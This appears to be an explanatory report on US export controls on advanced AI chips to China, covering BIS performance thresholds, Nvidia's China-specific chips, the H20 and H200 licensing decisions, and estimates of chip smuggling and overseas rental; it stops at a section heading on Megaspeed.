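# US–China controls on advanced AI chips: their effects on Chinese AI and on international AI governance

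## Why AI chips became a dispute between the United States and China

Since October 2022 the United States has required companies to get a government licence before selling the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China. This is an export control, a rule that governs whether goods, software or technology may leave a country or be passed on abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces US export controls. The United States has since tightened the chip controls, relaxed some of them and tightened them again. China has responded with a complaint at the World Trade Organization (WTO), restrictions on its own exports, and a long effort to make its own chips and build AI models that need less computing power. The dispute also affects diplomacy over AI, because the two countries produce most of the leading models.

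### What an AI chip does

The chips in dispute descend from graphics processors for computer games. Nvidia, the Californian company that dominates the market, began by making these in 1993. In 2012 researchers at the University of Toronto used its chips to build AlexNet, a program that learned to recognise objects in photographs, and Nvidia turned towards AI, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). An ordinary processor works through complicated instructions a few at a time, while a graphics processor does thousands of simple multiplications and additions at once. AI models need mostly this kind of arithmetic, because the computer repeatedly multiplies the input by the billions of numbers, called parameters, that make up the model.

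AI developers use computing power, which specialists call "compute", for both training and inference. Training builds a model from data, and inference is running the finished model for users. A rough calculation shows why nobody trains a large model on one chip. A big training run by the standards of 2024 might take 10^25 arithmetic operations. Nvidia's H100, a leading chip of 2022 and 2023, can perform about 10^15 operations a second at its peak and perhaps 40 per cent of that in practice. One H100 would therefore need close to 800 years, while ten thousand would need about a month. Answering a single question takes far less computation than training, but a popular service answers millions of people, so inference fills data centres too. By the end of 2025 the world's AI chips had the combined capacity of 17.1 million H100s, according to *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the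 yearly AI Index from Stanford University's AI institute, Stanford HAI.

A chip's usefulness depends on the speed of its memory as well as the speed of its arithmetic. To produce each token (a word or piece of a word), the chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory. If a model has 70 billion parameters at one byte each, memory that delivers 3.5 terabytes a second can supply them all 50 times a second, so a user gets at most about 50 tokens a second, however fast the chip multiplies. Operators can serve many users with each fetch, but that doesn't raise the limit for any one user. AI chips therefore use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which manufacturers stack and place right beside the processor.

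The links between chips matter for a similar reason. Thousands of chips training one model must keep exchanging results, and slow links leave fast chips idle. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), Nvidia first responded to the American controls by making the A800, a version of its A100 chip for China. It cut the link speed from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. A later chip for the Chinese market, the H20, had fewer computing cores than the H100 but kept fast memory, which suits inference. Because a chip can be weak on one measure and still be very useful, regulators have found it hard to decide which chips to restrict.

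### The supply chain and a point of control

Nvidia designs its chips but has them manufactured by TSMC, a Taiwanese contractor that makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI. Nvidia's designs supply over 60 per cent of the world's AI compute. Google and Amazon, which design their own chips, supply much of the rest, and China's Huawei has a small but growing share. Most high-bandwidth memory comes from two South Korean firms, SK Hynix and Samsung. Chipmakers print circuits on silicon with lithography machines, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the most advanced type, which uses extreme ultraviolet light. China's hopes of narrowing the gap rest partly on an older type that uses deep ultraviolet light, as Lee (2026) explains in *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?*

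TSMC, the two Korean memory makers and ASML are foreign companies, but the US government has leverage over them because advanced chip factories depend on American design software and manufacturing equipment. The industry is also concentrated in a few companies, so a government that wants to restrict AI chips has only a handful of firms to supervise, and a Chinese buyer whom Nvidia turns away cannot go to an equally good supplier outside the reach of US law.

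The US hold has limits. The United States had to negotiate with Japan and the Netherlands to bring their controls on chipmaking equipment closer to its own, and the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, notes that differences remain. China has its own chokepoint in rare earths, the metals used in magnets and many other products.

### Licences, the Entity List and goods made abroad

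A licence is permission from BIS for a particular export. Sellers must apply for one before shipping a product to a restricted destination if it meets the technical specifications on BIS's list of controlled items. In October 2022 BIS set a presumption of denial for most applications to send advanced chips to China, meaning it would refuse them unless the applicant showed good reason not to. In January 2026 it moved Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to case-by-case review, ABC News reports. Some exports were approved, but that July a commerce official, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that only a very small quantity had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*.

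The Entity List restricts exports by buyer. It names foreign companies and organisations that the US government considers a threat to its security or foreign policy. Sellers need a licence to supply them, even with many goods that other buyers can get without one. Officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments decide who goes on the list. The US government added Huawei in 2019.

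The list is weak because it covers only the firms it names. In November 2020 Huawei sold its Honor business to a consortium backed by the Chinese government. BIS never listed Honor, which resumed working with American suppliers, according to the Congressional Research Service. Controls on a whole country avoid that problem, but regulators must then decide which buyers count as Chinese. BIS stated on 31 May 2026 that sellers of advanced AI chips need a licence for any buyer whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, wherever the buyer is located, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). Trump administration officials disputed whether the earlier rules had ever left a gap.

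The foreign direct product rule is the least intuitive of these tools and probably the most powerful. It extends US law to goods made abroad if the goods, or the essential equipment in the factory that makes them, are the direct product of certain American technology or software. If a Chinese company designs an AI chip and orders it from TSMC in Taiwan, no American firm is party to the sale. But TSMC makes the chip with American equipment, so the sale needs a US licence if the chip is powerful enough to fall under the controls. A manufacturer that ignored the rule would risk losing access to that equipment.

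In 2020 BIS applied the rule to chips made for Huawei. In October 2022 it wrote two new versions, for advanced computing and for supercomputers, and tightened an existing one for 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List. It also began to require American citizens and companies to get licences before helping certain Chinese factories make advanced chips. The December 2024 rules added high-bandwidth memory and much more equipment, but offered exemptions to countries such as Japan and the Netherlands that adopted matching controls, according to *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. The controls now also applied to South Korean firms operating in China.

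### What each government says it wants

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set out the American case in its first rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). It wrote that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to speed up military decisions and logistics, improve autonomous weapons, design and test nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and monitor its citizens. BIS also cited China's declared intention to lead the world in AI by 2030. In the accompanying announcement, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), Alan Estevez, who then led BIS, described his task as keeping sensitive technology from China's military, intelligence and security services.

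The United States justifies controls on all of China, rather than only its army, by pointing to what Beijing calls military-civil fusion, its policy of removing barriers between commercial and military research. BIS argued that this policy makes it hard to tell which goods will end up in military hands, so checking individual buyers no longer works. People who accept this argument will find country-wide controls reasonable, while those who think the army gets little from civilian data centres will see them as falling mostly on ordinary business.

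American aims have also extended beyond military concerns. The Congressional Research Service describes the controls as an attempt to sustain the US lead in chips and AI and to slow China's development of competitive capabilities. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), interprets all the controls since 2022 as an effort to limit Chinese companies' access to compute for frontier models, the most capable of their time, for both civilian and military purposes.

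Beijing's objection has hardly changed in four years. The day after BIS announced the first rule, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning called it an abuse of trade measures to maintain "technological hegemony" (Reuters, *China says U.S. abusing trade measures with chip export controls*, 2022). A week later she accused Washington of overstretching the concept of national security, according to the state news agency Xinhua (2022). In the state-run *China Daily*, Ma (2022, *US' new chip export curbs seen as tech hegemony*) cited officials and experts who saw a systematic push to hold back China's rise in technology.

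In November 2026 BIS restricted remote access, which means using chips in a data centre over a network without owning or importing them. China's foreign ministry called this economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). "Long-arm jurisdiction" is a complaint that American law governs trade between China and third countries, as it does under the foreign direct product rule. The commerce ministry made the same complaint and threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

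China challenged the controls at the WTO on 12 December 2022. It claimed, among other things, that they breach the duty to treat member states alike and the general ban on export restrictions. *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies*, a page by the US Trade Representative's office, lists the articles China invoked. A spokesperson for the office replied that the WTO is not the place to discuss national security, according to TechNode's *China seeks shelter from WTO against US chip sanctions* (2022). The office lists the case as pending. A ruling might settle little because the United States has blocked appointments to the WTO's appeals body.

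Beijing's charge has some merit, because slowing a competitor has been one of Washington's aims. In August 2025 the US government approved sales of the H20 on condition that it receive 15 per cent of the proceeds, which is hard to reconcile with a case based on security. Some former US officials have said as much. But China's drive for self-sufficiency in chips began before the controls. A 2014 state plan aimed for a world-leading industry in every part of the supply chain by 2030.

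### Timeline, 2022 to 2026

| Date | Event | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 October 2022 | BIS announces controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment for China | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| 12 December 2022 | China opens a WTO case against the controls | USTR |
| October 2023 | BIS extends the controls to the chips Nvidia had adapted for China | Congressional Research Service |
| December 2024 | BIS adds high-bandwidth memory and puts 140 more firms on the Entity List | CSIS |
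| January 2025 | BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme | Morrison Foerster |
| May 2025 | BIS says it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule | Morrison Foerster |
| August 2025 | BIS approves sales of Nvidia's H20 to China | Congressional Research Service |
| October 2025 | Presidents Trump and Xi meet in South Korea and discuss chips | ABC News |
| December 2025 | Trump says Nvidia may sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25 per cent of proceeds going to the US | ABC News |
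| January 2026 | BIS begins case-by-case review for the H200 and similar chips | ABC News |
| 31 May 2026 | BIS says foreign subsidiaries of Chinese firms need licences too | Tech Times |
| 19 November 2026 | The rule on remote access takes effect | Morrison Foerster |
| 3 December 2026 | Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, answers senators' questions about smuggling | ABC News |

### Why the dispute matters beyond trade

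Multilateral AI governance is a loose term for states' attempts to set common rules for AI. No world body licenses models or inspects the data centres that train them. Governments talk in UN forums, meet at summits, negotiate technical standards through international bodies and sign agreements with one another, many of them non-binding. The subjects vary widely, and the events in Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026) include a summit in Kigali on what AI could do for African development and jobs. But two countries matter most when the subject is the risk from the most capable models. American organisations produced 59 notable models in 2025 and Chinese ones 35, by Stanford HAI's count, so a limit that either government rejected would leave out much of the field. The leaders who would have to approve any such limit are also involved in the chip dispute. When China's commerce ministry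 objected to the remote-access rule in November 2026, it complained that Washington was departing from the consensus between the two heads of state.

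## How US rules decide which chips may be sold to China

US export rules mostly set numerical limits, and a seller needs a licence for any chip that reaches them. Because the limits are published, chipmakers can design chips to stay just below them. Nvidia has done this twice for the Chinese market, and the US government moved to restrict the chips each time.

### October 2022: speed and links together

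The first rule, written by the Bureau of Industry and Security, covered a chip only if it met two conditions. Its links to other chips had to carry at least 600 gigabytes a second, not counting traffic to memory. Its speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length (number of binary digits) of the numbers it worked on, also had to be at least 4,800. Chips process shorter numbers faster, so multiplying by bit length puts speeds for different lengths on one scale. For example, 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers both come to 4,800.

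Nvidia's A100 only just met both thresholds for control. It performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of 4,992 (312 × 16) against a limit of 4,800, and its links run at exactly the threshold of 600 gigabytes a second. The A800, the version for China, had the same arithmetic speed but links of 400 gigabytes a second. Nvidia then made a version of the H100, which is about three times as fast as the A100, with links cut from 900 gigabytes a second to 400. This chip, the H800, scored more than three times the 4,800 limit, but Nvidia could sell it to Chinese customers without a licence because its links were below the threshold.

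The limits covered links between chips because slow links leave chips idle during training. But engineers can arrange the work to reduce that idle time, and the H800 kept its full speed at 16-bit arithmetic. A year later, BIS wrote that some chips outside its limits offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability".

### October 2023: total processing performance and performance density

In October 2023 BIS dropped the condition on links, which brought the A800 and H800 under control. It also tidied up the measure of speed and added a second one. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines them as follows:

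Total processing performance (TPP) = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

Performance density = TPP ÷ die area in square millimetres

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. In each step, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. The industry counts each step as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is normally the speed on the chip's data sheet. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the rules use the highest resulting TPP. The die is the piece of silicon that holds the circuits.

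Nvidia's data sheet lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second, but that figure assumes the chip can skip half of the numbers because they are zeros. BIS counts only "dense" arithmetic, with nothing skipped, so it uses about 989 trillion. The H100's TPP is therefore 989 × 16, or roughly 15,800. The 8-bit calculation gives the same TPP because the chip is twice as fast at half the bit length. Dividing TPP by the die area of 814 square millimetres gives a performance density of about 19.4.

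The H200 uses the same processor as the H100 with more and faster memory, so its TPP and density are the same as the H100's. The H20 performs only 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368. Analysts generally think it is an H100 die with most of the arithmetic units switched off. If so, its density is 2,368 ÷ 814, or 2.9.

The table applies the formulas to Nvidia's figures, rounded.

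| Chip | 16-bit speed (trillion operations a second) | TPP | Performance density | Memory speed (terabytes a second) | Link speed (gigabytes a second) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 2.0 | 600 |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 2.0 | 400 |
| H100 | 989 | 15,800 | 19.4 | 3.35 | 900 |
| H800 | 989 | 15,800 | 19.4 | 3.35 | 400 |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 4.0 | 900 |
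| H200 | 989 | 15,800 | 19.4 | 4.8 | 900 |

BIS used the two measures to create two tiers. A data-centre chip falls in the upper tier if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92. BIS presumed it would refuse licences for these chips. The lower tier covers chips with a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 and a density between 1.6 and 5.92, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density between 3.2 and 5.92. A seller of these chips could notify BIS and learn within 25 days whether the sale could go ahead without a licence. Chips not designed or marketed for data centres, such as gaming chips, are exempt below a TPP of 4,800.

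The density test prevents chipmakers from avoiding the upper tier by splitting a powerful design into a few smaller chips. If Nvidia split the H100 design into four, each chip would have a TPP of about 3,950, below the 4,800 threshold, and a customer could buy four times as many. But each would still have a density of 19.4, which would keep it in the upper tier. Nvidia would have to split the design into ten to bring each chip's TPP below 1,600. When calculating density, BIS counts only the area of silicon made with modern, non-planar transistors, so a designer can't lower the density by adding a large area of cheap, older circuitry.

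The H20 falls below both parts of the lower tier, so it needed neither a licence nor a notification. Its TPP is 2,368, just over 1 per cent below the 2,400 at which the first part begins, and its density is 2.9, below the 3.2 at which the second part begins. The design was wasteful, because the H20 uses as much silicon as an H100 but delivers only about 15 per cent of the arithmetic. Link speed no longer counted, so Nvidia could give the H20 the full 900 gigabytes a second that it had withheld from the H800.

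Washington did not object in principle to selling China less advanced AI chips. *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025) quotes Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, as saying that American firms "can, will and should sell AI chips" while holding back the best ones. It was unclear whether the H20 counted as one of the less advanced chips.

### Why a slow chip can be good at inference

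Total processing performance (TPP) measures only how fast a chip does arithmetic, so it is a fair guide to training, where arithmetic is usually the bottleneck. If ten thousand H100s need a month for a training run, ten thousand H20s would need six or seven.

Inference is different because memory speed limits how fast a chip can generate text for a single user. In the earlier example of a model with 70 billion parameters, the H20's memory can supply all of them 57 times a second and the H100's 48 times, so the H20 is faster for a single user. Its arithmetic speed hardly matters here, because each token takes about 140 billion operations and the H20 can do enough 8-bit operations for about 2,100 tokens a second, far more than its memory can support.

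The H20's advantage shrinks as more users share each fetch from memory. By this rough calculation, the H20 reaches its arithmetic limit at about 37 simultaneous users and the H100 at nearly 300, so a busy H100 can produce several times as many tokens in total. The H100 is also much faster at reading a long prompt, because the chip processes all the words of the prompt together and each fetch serves many words.

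The H20 has more memory than the H100, 96 gigabytes against 80. This helps because the chip must also store and repeatedly fetch data about each conversation, and that data grows as the conversation gets longer. The H20 therefore does best when a model writes long answers, as models that reason at length before replying often do. A limit based on TPP doesn't account for this advantage.

### December 2024: memory sold on its own

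BIS's next rule addressed memory but did not restrict the H20. It restricted stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by their "memory bandwidth density", the stack's bandwidth divided by its area. The limit is 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. A stack that delivers 800 gigabytes a second from 110 square millimetres would have a density of about 7.3, well above the limit. According to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024), the restriction covers every HBM stack in production. The foreign direct product rule extends it to foreign-made stacks.

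Advanced AI models need the capacity and bandwidth that high-bandwidth memory provides. In *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), the Bureau of Industry and Security justified controlling this memory by arguing that such models could support military intelligence, cyberattacks and mass surveillance, and make it easier for non-experts to develop weapons of mass destruction.

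BIS judges a memory stack sold on its own by its bandwidth density, but once a manufacturer has built the stack into a processor, Covington explains, BIS applies the limits for processors, which were still TPP and performance density. A Chinese company designing its own AI chips could therefore no longer buy HBM from South Korea without a licence, which BIS would refuse by default, while Nvidia could keep shipping H20s with fast memory attached. The rule hindered Nvidia's Chinese competitors much more than it limited what Nvidia could sell.

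BIS makes an exception for companies in China whose headquarters and ultimate parent are outside China and other countries under a US arms embargo, and presumes it will approve HBM exports to them. Under further conditions, American and allied firms can also send stacks that score below 3.3 directly to packaging plants, where workers join memory to processors.

### 2025: a worldwide rule and a change of mind

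In January 2025, just before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, with countries sorted into tiers, and placed controls on the weights of certain AI models. The rule mattered less for China than for countries that had never faced such limits, because BIS already refused licenses to sell China the best chips by default.

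Industry and American allies protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it, but it did not formally withdraw the rule. Parts of the rule had restated older BIS guidance, and Morrison Foerster notes that companies were unsure whether those parts still applied. In November 2026, BIS rescinded most of the rule, including the controls on model parameters, and also restricted remote access to chips.

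In April 2025, Nvidia told investors that it now needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, link bandwidth or a combination of the two. Officials cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The government was now restricting chips based on two properties that TPP does not measure, but it had told Nvidia directly instead of publishing a new formula. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion in inventory and purchase commitments.

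Three months later, in July 2025, the administration reversed itself and assured Nvidia that sales of the H20 could resume. It gave Nvidia's rival AMD the same assurance about its MI308 chip. Becher reports that the decision followed intense lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had held meetings at the White House and in Beijing. In August the administration added the condition that the government would take 15 per cent of the revenue.

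Few sales followed. Nvidia reported about $50 million of H20 revenue for the quarter that ended in October 2025, so a 15 per cent share would be $7.5 million. H20 revenue had been $4.6 billion in the quarter that ended in April, before the licence requirement cut sales short.

### January 2026: the H200, under conditions

On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China. This was a far bigger concession than allowing sales of the H20, because the H200 has 6.7 times the total processing performance (TPP) and faster memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the decision into effect on 15 January 2026 with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

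Under the rule, sellers still need a licence for the H200, and case-by-case review is open only to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 is well within both limits, with a TPP of about 15,800 and bandwidth of about 4,800 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X, which the rule also names, is only just within them. Its published speed of 1,307 trillion operations a second gives a TPP of about 20,900, and its memory bandwidth is 6,000 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, far above the limit. BIS appears to have chosen the chips first and then set the limits to include them.

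Still, the memory limit improves on TPP alone. It counts all the memory a chip uses, so a manufacturer can't get under the limit by moving some of it outside the chip's package.

The volume cap limits the total TPP of a product that a company exports to China and Macau to half the total TPP of the same product that it shipped for use in the United States between its launch and the date of the application. If Nvidia had shipped 800,000 H200s to American customers, it could send up to 400,000 to China. Because the count starts at launch, a chip that has sold well in the United States for years comes with a large allowance. A chip made only for China would have no allowance, so the cap, read literally, gives companies no reason to design another China-only chip like the H20.

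Applicants must also certify that exports won't delay any American order for advanced chips or divert factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users. They must confirm that the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons purposes. They must describe the buyer's physical security and its procedures for screening customers. They must also list any remote users that are in China or seven other countries, or that have parent companies there.

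If the buyer rents out computing power, the applicant must verify that the buyer won't pass on the parameters of models trained on the chips to anyone not disclosed in the application, unless BIS agrees. This condition is surprising because many leading Chinese developers release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Read literally, it would forbid a cloud company's customers from publishing models they trained on the chips.

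Before each shipment leaves, an independent laboratory must check the chips. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there, and have no financial stake in the buyer or seller. It confirms that TPP, memory bandwidth, link bandwidth and memory capacity are no higher than the application states, and it may test a sample from each batch. Testing guards against a company shipping more powerful chips than it described, but it can't establish who will later use the chips in China. For that, BIS relies largely on what buyers tell sellers, though BIS reserves the right to check.

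The rule applies only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS still presumes it will refuse if a Chinese company wants H200s for a data centre in Singapore, or if a seller wants to ship them to China from a third country. A Chinese company therefore has a better chance of getting the chips in China than abroad.

In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, justified the change by arguing that controlled sales of the H200 would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Critics think the sales help Chinese developers more than they help American industry. The dispute depends on how much the controls have held those developers back.

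### Can the government charge for an export licence?

There is serious doubt that the US government can legally take a 15 per cent share of H20 revenue. The US Constitution forbids taxes and duties on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the chip rules, forbids BIS to charge a fee for considering a licence application. The 15 per cent share looks like either an export tax or a licence fee. In 1998, in *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.*, the Supreme Court struck down a harbour charge on exports because it rose with the value of the cargo, which made it a tax rather than a payment for using the port. A percentage of sales has the same defect, since it also rises with the value of the goods.

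The government could answer that Nvidia agreed to pay, but it's doubtful that officials can legally demand, in exchange for a licence, a payment that Congress could not impose. In practice, it would be hard to find a plaintiff, because Nvidia, the obvious candidate, wanted the licences. In August 2025 Nvidia told investors that officials expected 15 per cent or more, but that the government had published no regulation requiring it.

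The arrangement for the H200 is cleverer. Trump described the government's 25 per cent as a tariff, according to ABC News, and a tariff is a tax on *imports*, which the Constitution allows. The January rule itself contains no charge, but it requires testing in the United States. TSMC makes these chips in Taiwan, so they have to enter the United States before they can go to China. A 25 per cent tariff on imported chips took effect on the same day as the rule, and Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) points out that the two use the same performance thresholds. The tariff would presumably apply to chips arriving for their laboratory test, according to The Computer & Internet Lawyer's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). The law firm Pillsbury likewise treats the rule as carrying out Trump's announcement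 of sales in exchange for a 25 per cent fee.

This has a much stronger legal basis than the H20 deal had. A challenger could still argue that a duty on goods imported only to be re-exported is in substance an export tax, particularly if most other buyers are exempt. A court would then have to decide whether the testing serves a real purpose or exists to create the import.

### Deliveries, and the bills in Congress

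BIS expected the January rule to add about 100 licence applications a year, but deliveries of the H200 were still tiny when Kessler testified in July 2026. The American conditions only partly explain this, because Beijing has its own reasons for limiting purchases from Nvidia. By the day BIS posted the rule, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, had described China as "rejecting" the chip (Roy 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*).

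So far, fewer chips have shipped to China than the January rule permits. If Beijing relented, the volume cap would allow large shipments without any further change in US policy.

That prospect worries many in Congress, where members of both parties have tried to take some of the decision away from BIS. The GAIN AI Act would have required chipmakers to serve American customers before selling to China. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defence bill in October 2025, but negotiators dropped it from the final text. BIS then adopted a milder version in the January rule, as the certification about American orders. In December 2025 a bipartisan group of senators introduced the SAFE Chips Act, which would bar the Commerce Department for 30 months from licensing chips better than those China could already buy. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved, by a wide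 margin, the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let Congress review and block sales of advanced chips to China, much as it can with arms sales. To become law, the bill would still have to pass both chambers, and the president would have to sign it or Congress override his veto.

These bills would make policy slower to change, which is a large part of their appeal to supporters. The 2018 act lets BIS put rules into effect without first proposing them and hearing comments, so the bureau was able to end the presumption of denial for the H200 within six weeks of Trump's announcement. It could restore the presumption just as fast. A limit in statute would bind the next administration as well as this one, but it would also become outdated as chips improve. A chip with a TPP of 4,800 was a leading chip in 2022, but by 2026 the government was willing to consider allowing sales to China of chips with more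 than four times that.

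## Smuggling, overseas rental and the rule of November 2026

Limits on sales matter less if Chinese companies can get or use restricted chips some other way. One way is smuggling, also called diversion, in which a company in a third country buys the chips and someone ships them to China without a licence, breaking US law. The other is rental, the usual form of remote access, in which Chinese companies use chips that stay in a data centre abroad, such as one in Malaysia. Tracking chips' locations can expose smuggling but does not address rental.

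Until November 2026, rental was widely thought to be legal. BIS concluded in January 2009 that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley. The chips' owner still could not be Chinese or have a Chinese parent company, and sellers could not knowingly supply certain military or weapons uses. The November rule came with assertions about whether earlier rentals were legal. Morrison Foerster calls those assertions contestable, so operators who relied on BIS's earlier opinions can't be sure their rentals were legal.

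### How many chips have reached China?

The largest prosecution involves servers made by the American company Super Micro. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged one of its co-founders with smuggling, as Grunewald (2026) recounts in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* Prosecutors allege that the defendants sent $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company and that most went on to China. The only specific amount they allege reached China is $510 million worth, in April and May 2025. The buyer was reportedly a firm in Bangkok. Grunewald points out that the servers would have needed over 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, while all of Thailand has a few hundred.

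Other cases are smaller. One that ended in a plea deal involved 1,776 H100s. In Singapore, the head of Aperia, one of Nvidia's first official cloud partners in the region, has pleaded not guilty to running a smuggling operation. According to Chinese financing filings, Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, rents banned Nvidia servers in China from a drone distributor. Moonshot disputes the filings.

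Trade records that name the chips show very little of the smuggling. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth only $13.4 million in total. C4ADS thinks these figures almost certainly understate the traffic.

Any estimate of the total therefore depends on a guess about how much smuggling goes undetected. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) extrapolated from known cases to a median estimate of about 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024. At the median, these chips would have supplied about 10 per cent of China's training capacity, with a range of 1 to 40 per cent.

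The research group Epoch AI has made the most detailed public estimate. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) expresses quantities in "H100-equivalents", the number of H100s that would provide the same computing speed. It approaches the total from two directions:

- **Chips leaving legal supply chains.** Epoch added up the allegations in indictments and press investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. It discounted these for false or exaggerated reports, then scaled them up for cases that nobody had detected. This gave a median of about 530,000.
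- **Chips on sale in China.** Epoch multiplied the number of vendors that journalists had found by the likely volume each sold, and added an allowance for sales that bypassed vendors. This gave a median of about 700,000.

Epoch combined the two into a median of 660,000, roughly a third of the computing power inside China.

The result depends heavily on the assumed detection rate. Epoch thought investigators and journalists had probably detected about a quarter of the smuggling, but allowed for anything from 10 to 80 per cent. The result also depends on two cases, Super Micro and the Singaporean company Megaspeed, which make up nearly 90 per cent of the alleged volume that Epoch itemised. If the Megaspeed allegation is wrong, that volume falls by more than a third.

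Epoch notes that its figure is close to those of CNAS and ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology. This agreement is weaker evidence than three independent estimates would be, because Epoch borrowed part of its resale model from CNAS and ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure.

The highest recent figure comes from SemiAnalysis, a firm that tracks the chip industry, which stated in November 2026 that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. In December, *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) presented some of the evidence. China's reported server imports from Taiwan are 75 times Taiwan's reported server exports to China. Much of that gap has an innocent explanation, since China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it first shipped them. Ordinary servers that pass through Malaysia also widen the gap.

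The prices of servers that reach China through Malaysia and Indonesia are better evidence. They average $350,000 to $450,000 each, about the price of a server with eight advanced AI chips and far more than an ordinary server. The average jumped in 2026. Licensed H200s shouldn't explain the jump, because the January rule covers only exports from the United States.

Still, the public statistics account for far less than 1.5 gigawatts. Nanos and colleagues find at least $11 billion of such trade in 2026. At $400,000 for a server with eight chips, that would be about 220,000 chips, which would draw less than half a gigawatt. For the rest, readers have to trust SemiAnalysis's private sources.

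Converting gigawatts into chips is also imprecise. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* estimated up to 1.5 million chips, assuming one kilowatt each. Including the rest of the server and the cooling, an H100 needs closer to 1.4 kilowatts and the newer chips about two, so 750,000 to 1.1 million chips is more plausible. Their total computing speed would be around the top of Epoch's range, though SemiAnalysis's estimate covers almost another year of smuggling.

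Rental is even harder to measure, because the chips never enter China and operators seldom publish their customer lists. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates all the compute available to China, including smuggled and rented chips, and finds that domestic chips and rental supply most of it. Grunewald thinks smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute.

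Chinese companies' rental of compute in American data centres may matter as well. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, projected that Chinese-owned compute in 2026 would be less than 5 per cent of American-owned compute. By her figures, renting a modest share of American cloud capacity, equal to less than 3 per cent of American-owned compute, could raise China's total by over 60 per cent. King doesn't claim to know how much Chinese companies actually rent.

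| Source | What it counts | Central estimate | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CNAS | Chips smuggled in 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| Epoch AI | Chips smuggled up to the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| Nanos and colleagues | Restricted Nvidia chips that reached China, as of late 2026 | More than 1.5 gigawatts | None given |
| ChinaTalk | All compute available to China, including rented chips | 2.8 million H100-equivalents | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

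### Megaspeed and Nvidia's change of position

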